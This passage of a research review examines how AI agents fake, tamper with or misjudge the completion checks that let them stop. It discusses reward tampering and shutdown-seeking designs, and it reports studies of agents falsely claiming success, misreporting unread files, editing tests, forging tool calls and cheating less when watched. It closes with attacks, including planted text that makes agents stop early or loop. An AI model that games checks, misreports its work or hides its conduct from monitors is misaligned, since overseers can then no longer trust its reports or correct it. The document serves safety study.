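"Improperly" means something different for the reward function and for its inputs. An agent tampers with the reward function if it breaks a condition that the designer assumed, such as that the agent will not edit the source code. For the inputs, the test is based on the relationship between the sensor readings and the features of the world that the task depends on. Some variation in this relationship is harmless, such as the change when a camera turns, but an agent tampers if it pushes the relationship outside the range that the designer intended. Holding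 a picture in front of a camera therefore counts as tampering, even though the camera still shows whatever is in front of it. In the parcel example, the image no longer depends on whether there is a parcel in the locker.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate both kinds on a small grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but at first the program rewards rocks. The agent can visit the user to have this corrected, or step on two special squares that switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. An ordinary reward maximiser does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. In another version, the special squares let the agent tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It gets the most reward by filling its whole view with fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

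Their definition of reward tampering excludes gaming, in which the agent exploits a badly specified reward function without interfering with the process. But they also describe input tampering as a kind of gaming in which false inputs make the function return the wrong reward. The overlap between tampering and gaming disappears if the definition of gaming requires true inputs.

Some strategies are still hard to classify as either faking or tampering. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes an agent that leaves the evaluator's code alone but produces work that is harder to assess, so the evaluation catches less. A coding agent could do this by writing code so tangled that a reviewer misses its faults. The paper offers only conjectures about when an agent would use this strategy.

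### A causal test for the incentive

Everitt and colleagues use a two-part test for whether an agent has an instrumental goal, meaning an event it pursues as a means to reward. The agent must be able to cause the event, and the event must increase the reward the agent observes. They apply the test using a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward, such as "photograph → camera image → reward".

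The test can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one, because an arrow in the diagram means only that one thing may affect another. For example, an agent whose reward function already returns the maximum in every situation has no reason to alter it, even though the diagram contains the path.

One can apply the test to a completion check by replacing the reward with whatever the agent uses to score its plans. If a robot scores plans by its later credence that it has succeeded, the path runs from the photograph to the pass to that credence, so the test doesn't rule out faking.

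Now suppose the robot cares only about the parcel. The camera's report can affect the parcel only through the robot's later choice to go back or stop. The paper shows that in such cases, the agent's only possible reason to influence the report is to make it more informative. So this robot may have a reason to wipe the lens, but not to hold a photograph in front of it.

That result assumes the robot will later interpret the report correctly, but under the certainty rule it won't. A robot that foresees this might even cover the lens until the parcel is inside, so that a false pass can't stop it too early.

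The test can also mislead if the robot has false beliefs, so the engineer has to draw the diagram that the robot believes, including its mistakes. An engineer who knows how lockers work would draw no arrow from the photograph to the parcel, and would conclude that a robot that wants only deliveries has no reason to fake the photograph. But a robot that trusts every pass may believe that the photograph causes the delivery, which would give it a reason to fake one.

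### The extra target

The parcel camera offers a target for each kind of reward tampering, and the certainty rule adds one more:

| Target | What the robot might do | As reward tampering | As an attack on a completion check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the camera sees | Hold up a photograph | Input tampering | Spoofing |
| The camera's message to the robot | Send a forged "pass" | Reward-function tampering (its output) | Spoofing |
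| The software or its criterion | Make it accept an empty locker | Reward-function tampering | Tampering |
| The pictures that train the software | Label empty lockers as full | Reward-function tampering (its feedback) | Tampering |
| The rule that turns a pass into certainty | Make "fail" count as "pass" | No direct counterpart | Tampering |
| None, because the criterion is too loose | Deliver a stranger's parcel | Excluded | Gaming |

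The certainty rule has no direct counterpart in reward tampering because a reward-maximising agent tries to get more reward and doesn't have to conclude anything from it. An agent with a completion check has to read the result, set its credence and enter its stopping state, and someone can interfere with any of these steps without touching the check. The camera's log could then correctly show "fail" while the robot was certain it had succeeded, and an owner who inspected only the camera would find nothing wrong.

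*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives a similar example from software. Self-improving agents rewrite their own harness, the program that runs the model, scores its results and decides which version to keep. In the example, most of the edits are harmless, but two lines replace the accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. The evaluation may have been sound, but anything that reads the saved file will find a perfect score.

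In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen thinks that reward-function tampering isn't a real problem for agents that plan with a model of the world. If such an agent knows its reward function, it doesn't need to model that function as part of the world, so it never considers changing it. The agent would still interfere with its observations. Even if Cohen is right about reward, this is little reassurance about completion checks in coding, where the tests are often files in the folder the agent is working on. The agent has to model those files to do its job, and the two models that Redwood Research trained on coding tasks learned to edit them.

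### What happens after the fake

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up reward over many steps. Suppose a reward-maximising robot has taped a photograph over the lens and receives a reward of 1 at each step until someone notices. If the chance of discovery is 1% per step, the robot can expect a total of about 100. If it hides the tape well enough to cut the chance to 0.1%, it can expect about 1,000, so it has a strong reason to protect the fake. By contrast, an agent that needs to pass a completion check only once gets its whole score at that moment, so it loses nothing if the owner tears down the photograph a minute later.

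This difference shrinks if the checks recur. A robot that delivers 200 parcels a day faces 200 checks. If it considers the later checks when it plans, it may prefer corrupting the software once to holding up 200 photographs.

Self-improving agents are in a similar position, because each version inherits the last one's edits. Wang and colleagues had a language model audit published runs of five such systems. The share of iterations with at least one suspected case of tampering ranged from 18.3% to 84.6%, and tampered edits often persisted in the lineage of the best agent. Their definition of tampering doesn't require intent, so some of these cases may be careless engineering.

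The two agents also differ in what they pursue after a successful fake. The reward maximiser still pursues the next reward, and it is well placed to protect the source. Ring and Orseau compare its use of the delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations, to human drug use. But they point out that this agent, unlike a human addict, can still reason and take in information. It has to falsify only the reward and can see everything else as it is. An agent under the certainty rule has nothing left to pursue if it has no other goals and something breaks the tie in favour of stopping.

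Certainty also removes one motive for self-deception. A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a LessWrong post about agents that aim for "good enough", considered an agent that must never let its expected utility fall below some level. Once it reached that level, it would blind itself or turn itself off, because new information could only risk pushing its expected utility back below it. A robot with a credence of 1 that it has succeeded has no such reason to turn off its camera, since nothing it sees can lower that credence.

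For the same reason, the falsely certain robot's error is hard to correct. The robot doesn't resist correction, but its owner can't change its mind by repairing the camera and rerunning the check. Someone has to reset its credence directly or send another robot. If an engineer repairs a tampered reward process, the reward maximiser gets less reward and has to earn it again. But the reward maximiser has a reason to prevent the repair, and on the grid of rocks and diamonds it can avoid correction by walking around the user.

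The owner must first discover that something is wrong. A reward maximiser that has tampered keeps reporting excellent results, so the owner has many chances to compare them with the state of the lockers. A false pass leaves a single log entry, identical to the one for a real delivery, and the robot stands still afterwards in both cases.

Reward tampering can also be hard to detect, especially if the agent hides it. Wang and colleagues tested their auditing model on edits they had planted. It found about 75% of the tampered edits when it had to locate them itself, and wrongly flagged about 6% of the matching harmless ones. The model had access to the full set of changes and the original files, while someone who sees only a log entry that reads "pass" has much less evidence.

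### Is a faked stop less dangerous?

The main reason to think that faking a completion check is less dangerous than reward tampering is that energy, computers and materials are useful to an agent only while it has something left to do. An agent that has halted will not compete with anyone for resources, even if a faked check caused it to halt.

A reward-seeking agent may have no such end point. Ring and Orseau consider one whose environment can overwrite its program, which would in effect kill it. In their special case, the program can only be the original agent or a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the delusion box to show a reward of 0. The original agent can set the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, so it receives the maximum reward exactly when its program is intact.

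Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent with a survival agent, whose only task is to preserve its own code. The survival agent scores 1 at each step if its code is unchanged, and here the reward-seeking agent scores 1 under the same conditions. They conclude in Statement 6 that the optimal reward-seeking agent, which already knows how its environment works, is equivalent to the optimal survival agent. The argument covers only this special case, but they expect similar behaviour more widely, including from agents that have to learn about their environment.

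An agent that wants to survive isn't necessarily aggressive, and might instead spend its life hiding. They also argue that a survival agent will stop exploring in some environments, because once it thinks an action is likely enough to delete its code, even for a single step, it never tries that action again.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about advanced reward-seeking agents, and Cohen and Hutter summarise it in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* (The Conversation). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is, and a camera that shows the number to the agent. The number on the box has always matched the number the camera records, so the agent can't tell which one determines its reward. It can find out by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the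 box and the camera. Its reward then matches the paper, and from then on it tries to maximise the number the camera records.

The agent now acts to keep a 1 in front of the camera forever. It can always use more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference, so it competes with people for all the usable energy on Earth. The argument assumes, among other things, that the agent can test the two possibilities without giving up much and that a sufficiently advanced agent would beat humans in a contest for control. The paper presents these assumptions as plausible, but each is open to dispute.

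Much of this danger comes from the agent needing to keep seeing a 1 forever. An agent that needs to see a 1 only once has no reason to defend the signal afterwards, but it still has to get that 1, and people may be in the way.

When the delivery robot scores plans by its later credence, the photograph scores 0.90 and carrying the parcel scores 0.60. If a guard stands in front of the camera, the robot will accept up to 0.30 in extra effort to deceive or overpower the guard, because beyond that point carrying the parcel scores higher. If honest delivery is impossible, it will accept up to 0.90. The robot doesn't count harm to the guard unless the designer included it in the score. A one-pass agent's gain from force is therefore limited, but it is largest when the agent cannot do the job honestly.

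The certainty rule also leaves in place the doubts the robot has before it passes the check, such as whether its photograph is good enough or whether someone will interrupt. Bostrom's argument about endless checking applies to those doubts, so a strict maximiser with free resources would keep improving its preparations. How far it goes depends on what happens if it fails. A robot that can try again gains little from elaborate preparation, but one whose owner would switch it off after a single failed attempt has a reason to first remove the owner's ability to switch it off.

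Ring and Orseau foresee something similar for their goal-seeking agent, which needs to reach its goal only once. If the environment can destroy the agent, it may first look for a safe state in which it can use the delusion box for long enough. They suggest it could reach that state by hiding, by negotiating or by "eliminating threats".

### Helpers that carry on

A stopped agent may leave other machines running. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, a talk about building a superintelligent machine that doesn't mind being switched off, Tyler points out that such a machine might build other machines or subcontract its work. If its owner then switched it off, its "minions and hired help" could still be working on the original task.

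The delivery robot could do this in a small way. Suppose it writes a script that feeds the camera a recorded picture of a full locker. The robot receives its pass and stops, but nothing in its certainty rule requires it to shut down the script. The script keeps running, and the next robot to use the locker gets a false pass without having done anything wrong.

A capable agent may also prefer helpers that don't depend on it. Cohen describes an agent that starts a helper to gain power and control the original agent's reward. The agent would design the helper to keep working alone, because a plan that failed when someone unplugged the original would have an unnecessary weakness. That argument is about an agent that wants to secure its reward for the long term. An agent that only needs to pass its check once has less reason to build such a durable helper, but it also has no reason to add an off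 switch unless its designer gave it a reason to.

Tyler argues that if the agent cares about what happens after it stops, it has a reason to leave helpers behind to manage events, but if it doesn't care, it may push its problems past the stopping date. For example, an agent that valued nothing after 2100 might leave waste that became harmful in 2101. Tyler suggests putting the agent into a quiet state before switching it off, in which its utility depends on stopping the things that used to earn it utility. The agent would then have a reason to recall its subcontractors and shut down its helpers. It would also have to count the machines it builds as parts of itself. He thinks these measures would be fairly effective, but not complete protection.

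A completion check's stopping state has to cover everything the agent started. An agent that fakes its check with a photograph leaves little to clean up, but one that had to break into a well-guarded system may leave behind stolen access, running programs and other agents.

### An AI that wants to be shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose making an AI safer by giving it a single final goal, to be shut down. Its designers would put obstacles in its way and remove them once it had done useful work. For example, they might lock the shutdown button in a safe that only a skilled hacker could open, and offer the AI access in return for completing tasks. If the AI learned to hack, it would open the safe and shut itself down, so the goal would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities.

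Goldstein and Robinson call Bostrom's problem of endless checking "entrenchment" and trace it to three assumptions: the agent maximises expected utility, never entirely rules out anything that could happen, and values only reaching its goal. The certainty rule drops the second assumption, because the agent treats failure as impossible once the check passes. Goldstein and Robinson instead give the agent the goal of shutting down, which leaves no agent to keep checking. They add that an agent can be wrong about having made a thousand paperclips but perhaps can't falsely believe that it has ceased to exist, in which case it can't fool itself into thinking it has reached the goal of shutdown.

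This works only if shutdown means the end of the agent. They also suggest defining shutdown as computing use below some threshold, but an agent might make the meter read too low or move its work to another machine. They acknowledge a related problem in training. An AI rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about the button itself, and then disable the button so that pressing it no longer causes a shutdown.

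*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way for the goal to go wrong. An agent whose goal is to stop once may learn to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and then stay on to keep collecting reward for taking them.

By this proposal's logic, an agent that stops by faking its completion check has failed fairly safely. Goldstein and Robinson write that if their AI shuts down without doing its work, its designers have learned that the obstacles were too weak, and should be relieved that its only goal was to shut down. But a tripwire is useful only if someone notices it has gone off. Designers can easily notice an AI that is off while its tasks are unfinished, but a robot that has forged a pass appears to have finished the job. To use the certainty rule as a tripwire, a designer would need an independent way to find out how the robot got its pass.

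Soares and colleagues objected in 2015 that an AI with a reason to want shutdown would manipulate people into shutting it down, and might behave as badly as possible until they did. Goldstein and Robinson see two worries in this objection, that the manipulation could do harm and that people might shut the AI down so often that it would be useless.

They reply that both are problems with the design of the obstacles. If an AI that is supposed to draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, the designers can shut it down and change the next version so that this is no longer a good way to get turned off. For instance, the designers could respond to bad behaviour with a "slow shutdown", which leaves the AI almost off but without enough computing power to manipulate anyone or speed up the shutdown. The AI might then judge that it would shut down sooner by doing its work.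 They argue that the objection is decisive only if someone can show that no set of obstacles could work, though they are open to that possibility for a superintelligent AI.

The reply is reasonable for disturbing pictures, because the designers can survive the first attempt and learn from it. It is much weaker for an AI whose quickest way to get people's attention is to cause a disaster. An AI that wants only to be shut down has no reason to avoid harm that brings its shutdown closer.

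Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops a similar idea, in which an AI that cannot shut itself down has shutdown as its primary goal and useful work as a secondary one. He warns that the AI must not achieve shutdown by blowing up the world. It also should not first create other powerful AI systems to make sure that the shutdown has succeeded. Creating them would bring back Bostrom's endless checking, because the new systems would keep checking after the original agent had shut down.

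Goldstein and Robinson are less worried about helpers. A shutdown-seeking AI that builds other AIs faces the same risks as human designers, since its creations might learn the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly. They expect it to choose a safe design, quite possibly another shutdown-seeking AI. It has a reason to control its helpers while they could still prevent its own shutdown, but no reason to care what they do after that. A robot that is already certain its parcel has arrived also has no reason to care what its helpers do next.

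## Do present AI agents fake or misjudge the checks that let them stop?

Today's AI agents often stop before finishing a job and report that it is done, and some tamper with the tests that grade them. There is much less evidence that they do this in order to stop. In the most informative experiments, an agent could end its run just as easily by admitting failure, so a false claim of success might earn it approval but would not let it stop sooner.

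A user who sees only the word "done" can't tell several different problems apart. The agent may have made an honest mistake by relying on a check that was too weak. It may have claimed success without any grounds, for example by reporting that it had read a file it never opened. Or it may have interfered with the check. Experiments in which researchers tell models to attack a verifier can't separate these cases, because they show what a model is able to do rather than what it chooses to do.

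### Stopping after too weak a check

Setting up the software from an old research paper is a good test of whether an agent knows when it has finished, because software can install without errors and still be unable to run the paper's experiment. *DeployBench* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 51 of these jobs, each on a fresh virtual machine with the paper and its code. After each attempt, a program tried to run a small version of one of the paper's experiments. The agents never saw this program, so they had to decide for themselves when the job was done.

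The agents failed in 181 of 255 runs. In 102 of those failures, the agent ended the run itself before reaching any time or step limit, and in 60 of the 102 it reported success. Agents also chose to stop in 59 of the successful runs. They therefore decided to stop 161 times in total, and the software worked in 37% of those cases.

| Model | Failed runs that the agent ended | Of these, reported as a success |
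|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 12 of 25 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5 of 27 | 5 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 15 of 37 | 15 |
| Grok-4.20 | 28 of 45 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 42 of 47 | 17 |

Whenever one of the three strongest models ended a failed run, it reported success. In all 32 cases it had first run a meaningful test of the software, but the test checked the wrong thing or was weaker than the hidden test. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex installed AdaLoRA, a parameter-efficient method for fine-tuning language models, and wrote a test that applied it to a toy model. The test passed and the agent stopped. The paper's own experiment needed another library, which the agent had never installed because the toy model didn't use it.

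This looks like honest misjudgement, and the instructions encouraged it. The agents were told to run "a simple smoke test" (a quick check that the software works at all) and not to run the full experiments, so an agent whose smoke test passed had done roughly what it was told. Agents also didn't need to claim success to stop, because reporting partial success or failure ended the run too. GPT-5.4-Mini may have given up easily, since its failed runs lasted 5.8 minutes on average and its successful ones 10.2. But in most of the failed runs that it ended, it didn't claim success.

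A second benchmark is closer to the parcel robot. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had models write code to control a simulated two-armed robot in 25 tasks, such as stacking three bowls or putting bread in a skillet. The model could use the robot's cameras and contact sensors. To finish, it called a function named "done" and stated whether it had succeeded. A hidden verifier then scored the attempt from the simulation's records, and the model never received the result.

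Nine combinations of model and control software made 675 attempts, of which 184 succeeded. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the best at both the tasks and judging its own work. It failed 20 times, admitted 14 failures, wrongly claimed success in 3 and ran out of its allowance before making a claim in the other 3. Claude Opus 5 wrongly claimed success in 13 of 38 failures when it used the benchmark's own control software, and in 11 of 41 when it used Claude Code. Across all nine combinations, agents made a claim in 146 of the failed attempts and falsely claimed success in 74 of those, about half. Agents reported failure after succeeding only twice.

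Some of these errors were easy to make because the instructions stated the goal but not the verifier's tolerances. An agent could see a can in a plastic box without knowing that the can had to be within 4 cm of a particular point. The agents also don't seem to have been quick to stop. They could have called "done" at any moment, but more than half of all attempts continued until a limit ended them. Lyu and colleagues did not test whether the false claims came from a learned preference for reporting success, though the lopsided errors are consistent with one.

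### Claiming success without grounds

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents claimed with what had happened in a database. One set of runs came from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents use simulated apps for tasks such as payments, music and shopping. When the agent finishes, it writes "success" or "fail" in a status field, and a separate program checks whether the right data changed. Agents had written "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs (75.8%).

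That figure is a share of failed runs, not of all runs. It leaves out 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without writing a status, and two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The models were old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. For newer models, Advani used a benchmark of simulated customer service. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations (36%), the agent told the customer it had completed an action, such as a refund, when it had not. The share ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani found these claims by searching for typical phrases, and a human reader agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

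In AppWorld, an agent that falsely reported success had typically looked at a lot of data, such as lists of liked songs or payment cards, and then declared the task complete without changing anything. In the customer-service runs, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to reason that the action should have worked and then told the customer that it had. An agent like this may well believe what it reports, but it has reached that belief without evidence. A wish to stop explains little of this, at least in AppWorld, because writing "fail" also ended the run.

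Claude Code's /goal command uses a second model that is supposed to catch false claims of success by reading the record. Advani gave five models the records of customer-service conversations and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.64. Giving it the full specification of the task didn't help.

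The judges seem to have treated confident wording as evidence of success. Among conversations where the task had failed, three of the judges rated those with phrases such as "successfully" as more complete than those that admitted failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The records did contain useful clues, since a simple classifier trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If a reviewer read only the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier's selection would include 72% of the false successes, while the best judge's would include 13%. The classifier also depends on surface wording, and rewriting an admission of failure in a confident style changed its verdict in about a fifth to a quarter of cases.

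Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, with a best score of 0.54, but this result shows much less. All the AppWorld runs in that comparison had failed, and they differed only in whether the agent admitted it. The judges had to say whether the agent had completed the task, so a perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored 0.5.

False success made up only 3% of failures in telecoms support, one part of the customer-service benchmark. This may be because the simulated customer could also inspect and change the state of the device, so someone other than the agent could see whether the fix had worked. But telecoms was the only domain where the customer could do this, and it differed from the others in other ways.

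With refunds and bookings, an agent can be mistaken about whether an action took effect. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) left less room for this kind of mistake in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* by checking only whether agents had done what they said they did. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fit within each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as read if one distinctive line of it had reached the model. The researchers measured this from the transcript, and another model classified what the agent said in its report about its coverage.

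Twelve models made 1,140 runs, and in 774 of them (67.9%) the agent left at least one file unread. In their reports on those 774 runs, agents claimed a complete review in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the unread files in 27.5%, and admitted leaving files unread in 19.6%. The share of misleading reports, counting both false claims and omissions, ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Requiring agents to delegate part of the review to other agents increased the number of files read, but when the review was still incomplete, 83% to 100% of reports were misleading, depending on the model.

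The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file.

These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. Some agents may also have lost track of what they had opened, although the record was available to them.

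Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Graders in training may have rewarded both finished work and convincing false reports of it because they couldn't tell them apart. OpenAI has given a similar explanation for its model o3's false claims about its own actions. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, and so never learned that the difference mattered. Under either explanation, the false report comes from what training rewarded. Saving effort could explain why an agent skips files, but not why it lies about them, since an honest report would also have ended the run.

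### Interfering with the check

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models that had learned to make tests appear to pass in the company's own coding environments, which it used for training. According to Smyth and colleagues, this cheating led to much broader misbehaviour, which standard safety training then removed in chat-like evaluations but not in those where the model worked as an agent. Because false passes earned reward, reward clearly produced the cheating, but this doesn't show whether the models wanted reward or had only picked up a habit that it strengthened.

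A more literal case of spoofing occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to game a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tested ways to tamper with them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of forged tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, according to Smyth and colleagues. Tool calls record an agent's actions, so these agents were inventing evidence of work for whoever would judge it.

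The security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each model's agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the lowest rate was 0.8%, for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the highest was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) lists 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

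These rates cover more than faked completion checks. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files and deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. That is bad behaviour, but the agent did free the space. The share of runs with a faked check is therefore at most the published rates and may be much lower.

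*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of the institute's own tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tasks, the model has to find a string of characters hidden inside a simulated system, and having the string is supposed to show that it broke in by the intended route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models in these tests, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, and that GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%.

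A low rate may also be misleading, because a model might behave better when it knows someone is measuring it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on a task with a planted temptation to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice describes these results as very tentative, and also reports that some of Fable 5.2's cheating was hard to spot because the model had misstated the numbers in its own code and the solutions looked honest at first reading.

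### Agents that learn what the check accepts

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to isolating a motive. Agents received programming problems in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The rules forbade editing the tests or writing code that singled out their inputs, and an agent could pass the faulty test only by breaking them. An agent that couldn't complete the task as specified could write ABORT and explain why. Editing the test file would be tampering, but writing code that returns the expected wrong answer is closer to gaming, because the agent leaves the check intact and submits real code.

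When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team agents not given it. Comparing single agents with and without the sentence would have been cleaner, but the 7% rate for agents working alone suggests that the sentence made most of the difference.

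The sentence told the agents only what the verifier would accept. It did not permit cheating or mention stopping, yet many more agents then broke an explicit rule to satisfy the verifier. This fits Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3's honesty depended on what it believed its grader would reward. It does not fit a desire to stop, because submitting honest code or writing ABORT would also have ended the task.

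Other results are harder to explain by approval alone. Once the team's shared record showed a teammate's cheat labeled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. But in an experiment where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. An agent aiming only for acceptance would have little reason to copy a rejected method. Part of the effect probably came from the record showing agents how to get past a test they had been failing.

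Some agents may also have been mistaken about the right answer. When the record included a note that the test was faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% for the older model gpt-4.1, so a few of its agents may have assumed that an accepted answer must be correct. For gpt-5.6-luna, copying fell only from 95% to 81%, so most of its agents still copied the answer after reading that the test was wrong.

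Cheating persisted within a conversation. When given a new problem and an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. Cheating also spread in networks of 256 agents, where 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A warning from an honest teammate helped mostly before the system had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one labelled "accepted".

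Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments. It saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. But Gray Swan reports a 4.1% cheating rate for the same model, and it cheated about 30% of the time in an unfinished benchmark that peralice describes. A model evidently has no single cheating rate that people could look up before trusting it with a completion check. The rate depends on the temptation, on what the model has seen other agents do, and on how the researchers define cheating.

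### The missing experiment

None of these agents becomes certain of success in the way the certainty rule requires. Some of the AppWorld agents went back to work after announcing they had finished.

The studies also can't show whether the prospect of stopping gives an agent a reason to fake a check, because the agents could always stop without faking one. A Ralph loop or a /goal command, by contrast, sends the agent back to work until something accepts the result. To test whether the prospect of stopping matters, researchers would have to give agents the same task and the same fakeable check, and vary only whether a pass ends the work. Some agents would be told that the session will close as soon as the check passes, and others that a pass will be recorded but followed by more work of the same kind, up to a fixed total.

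It would help to vary approval separately. Half the agents in each condition could learn that the check decides whether their work is accepted, and the other half that a different, hidden test will decide. The possible motives then predict different patterns:

| If the agent mainly... | Then it fakes more often when... |
|---|---|
| wants to stop | a pass ends the work, whether or not it decides acceptance |
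| wants approval | a pass decides acceptance, whether or not it ends the work |
| follows a fixed habit | neither matters, and it fakes at a similar rate throughout |
| is honest but mistaken | neither matters, and it rarely fakes but often misjudges |

The comparison should cover only what happens up to the first pass, because agents that have to keep working afterward have more chances to cheat. Until the first pass, the agents in every condition face the same situation and differ only in what they expect a pass to bring. The main test should also remove the option to write ABORT, which let agents in Vaid's experiments stop honestly without a pass. A second version could restore that option to test whether an easy way to give up makes faking less common.

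To tell faking from misjudgement, the researchers need to recognise a fake without guessing at the agent's intentions. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) is suitable because its command-line and coding tasks contain planted loopholes whose use a program can detect. The researchers could also ask each agent, after a pass, how likely it is that the task is really done, and offer it another check that uses none of its budget. An honest but mistaken agent should give a high probability, while one that knows it faked the pass should give a low one if it answers truthfully. The answers would also show how close a pass brings an ordinary agent to certainty.

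The experiment is feasible for models that cheat fairly often. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in cheating from 5% to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires roughly 430 runs per condition, and Vaid's experiments involved more than 20,000 agents in total. For a model that cheats as rarely as GPT-6.2 Astra does in Gray Swan's scenarios, detecting a rise from 0.8% to 1.6% would take about 2,900 runs per condition. The prompts would also have to avoid any hint of a test, since a single sentence cut Fable 5.2's cheating by four fifths.

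## How can an outsider make an agent stop too early or never stop?

An outsider can make an agent stop too early by forging a passing result on its completion check, or keep it running by hiding a real one. Researchers have directly measured agents being kept running: text planted in the material they read made them take, on average, two to four times as many steps as usual. There is less evidence that outsiders can make agents stop early. Attackers have tricked agents into skipping a safety step, and defenders have tricked hacking agents into reporting fake secrets as real, but these experiments did not measure whether the agents stopped sooner.

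### Who gains from each attack

A thief might forge a passing check result so that the delivery robot abandons a parcel it has dropped. A courier firm paid for each confirmed delivery might forge one to collect money for deliveries it never made. Others might hide a real pass so that the agent keeps working, which could run up a rival's computing bill or tie up a machine that someone else needs. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025), a study of the security of agents' language models, lists both "premature task termination" and infinite loops among attackers' objectives, as forms of denial of service.

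When an AI agent is attacking a company's website, the company may also want the agent to stop too early or never stop. It may try to make the agent conclude that it has already stolen what it was sent to steal, or keep it working on a worthless copy of the site. Much of the evidence on forged success comes from experiments with such defenses.

### Where an attacker can interfere

Between the locker and the robot's decision to stop, there are several places to interfere, and each one serves both aims:

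| Point of entry | To forge a pass | To hide a true pass |
|---|---|---|
| The scene in front of the sensor | Hold up a photograph of a full locker | Cover the lens |
| The sensor's signal | Replay a recording of a full locker | Replay a recording of an empty one |
| The verifier | Make it accept an empty locker | Make it reject every parcel |
| The message reporting the result | Change "fail" to "pass" | Change "pass" to "fail", or send an error |
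| Text the agent reads | Plant a record that the job is done | Plant a claim that work remains |

Industrial systems have long faced attacks on their sensor signals. *NoiSense* (2017), a paper on detecting false sensor data, describes attackers who swap two sensors' readings over the network, alter readings in transit or replay old ones. NoiSense recognises each sensor by the noise in its signal, but it may miss a replay because the recording contains the same noise.

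For software agents, the message often comes from a tool. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) tests attacks on agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting language models to tools. In one class of attack, a tool returns a false error. An agent that received one after finishing its work might repeat it.

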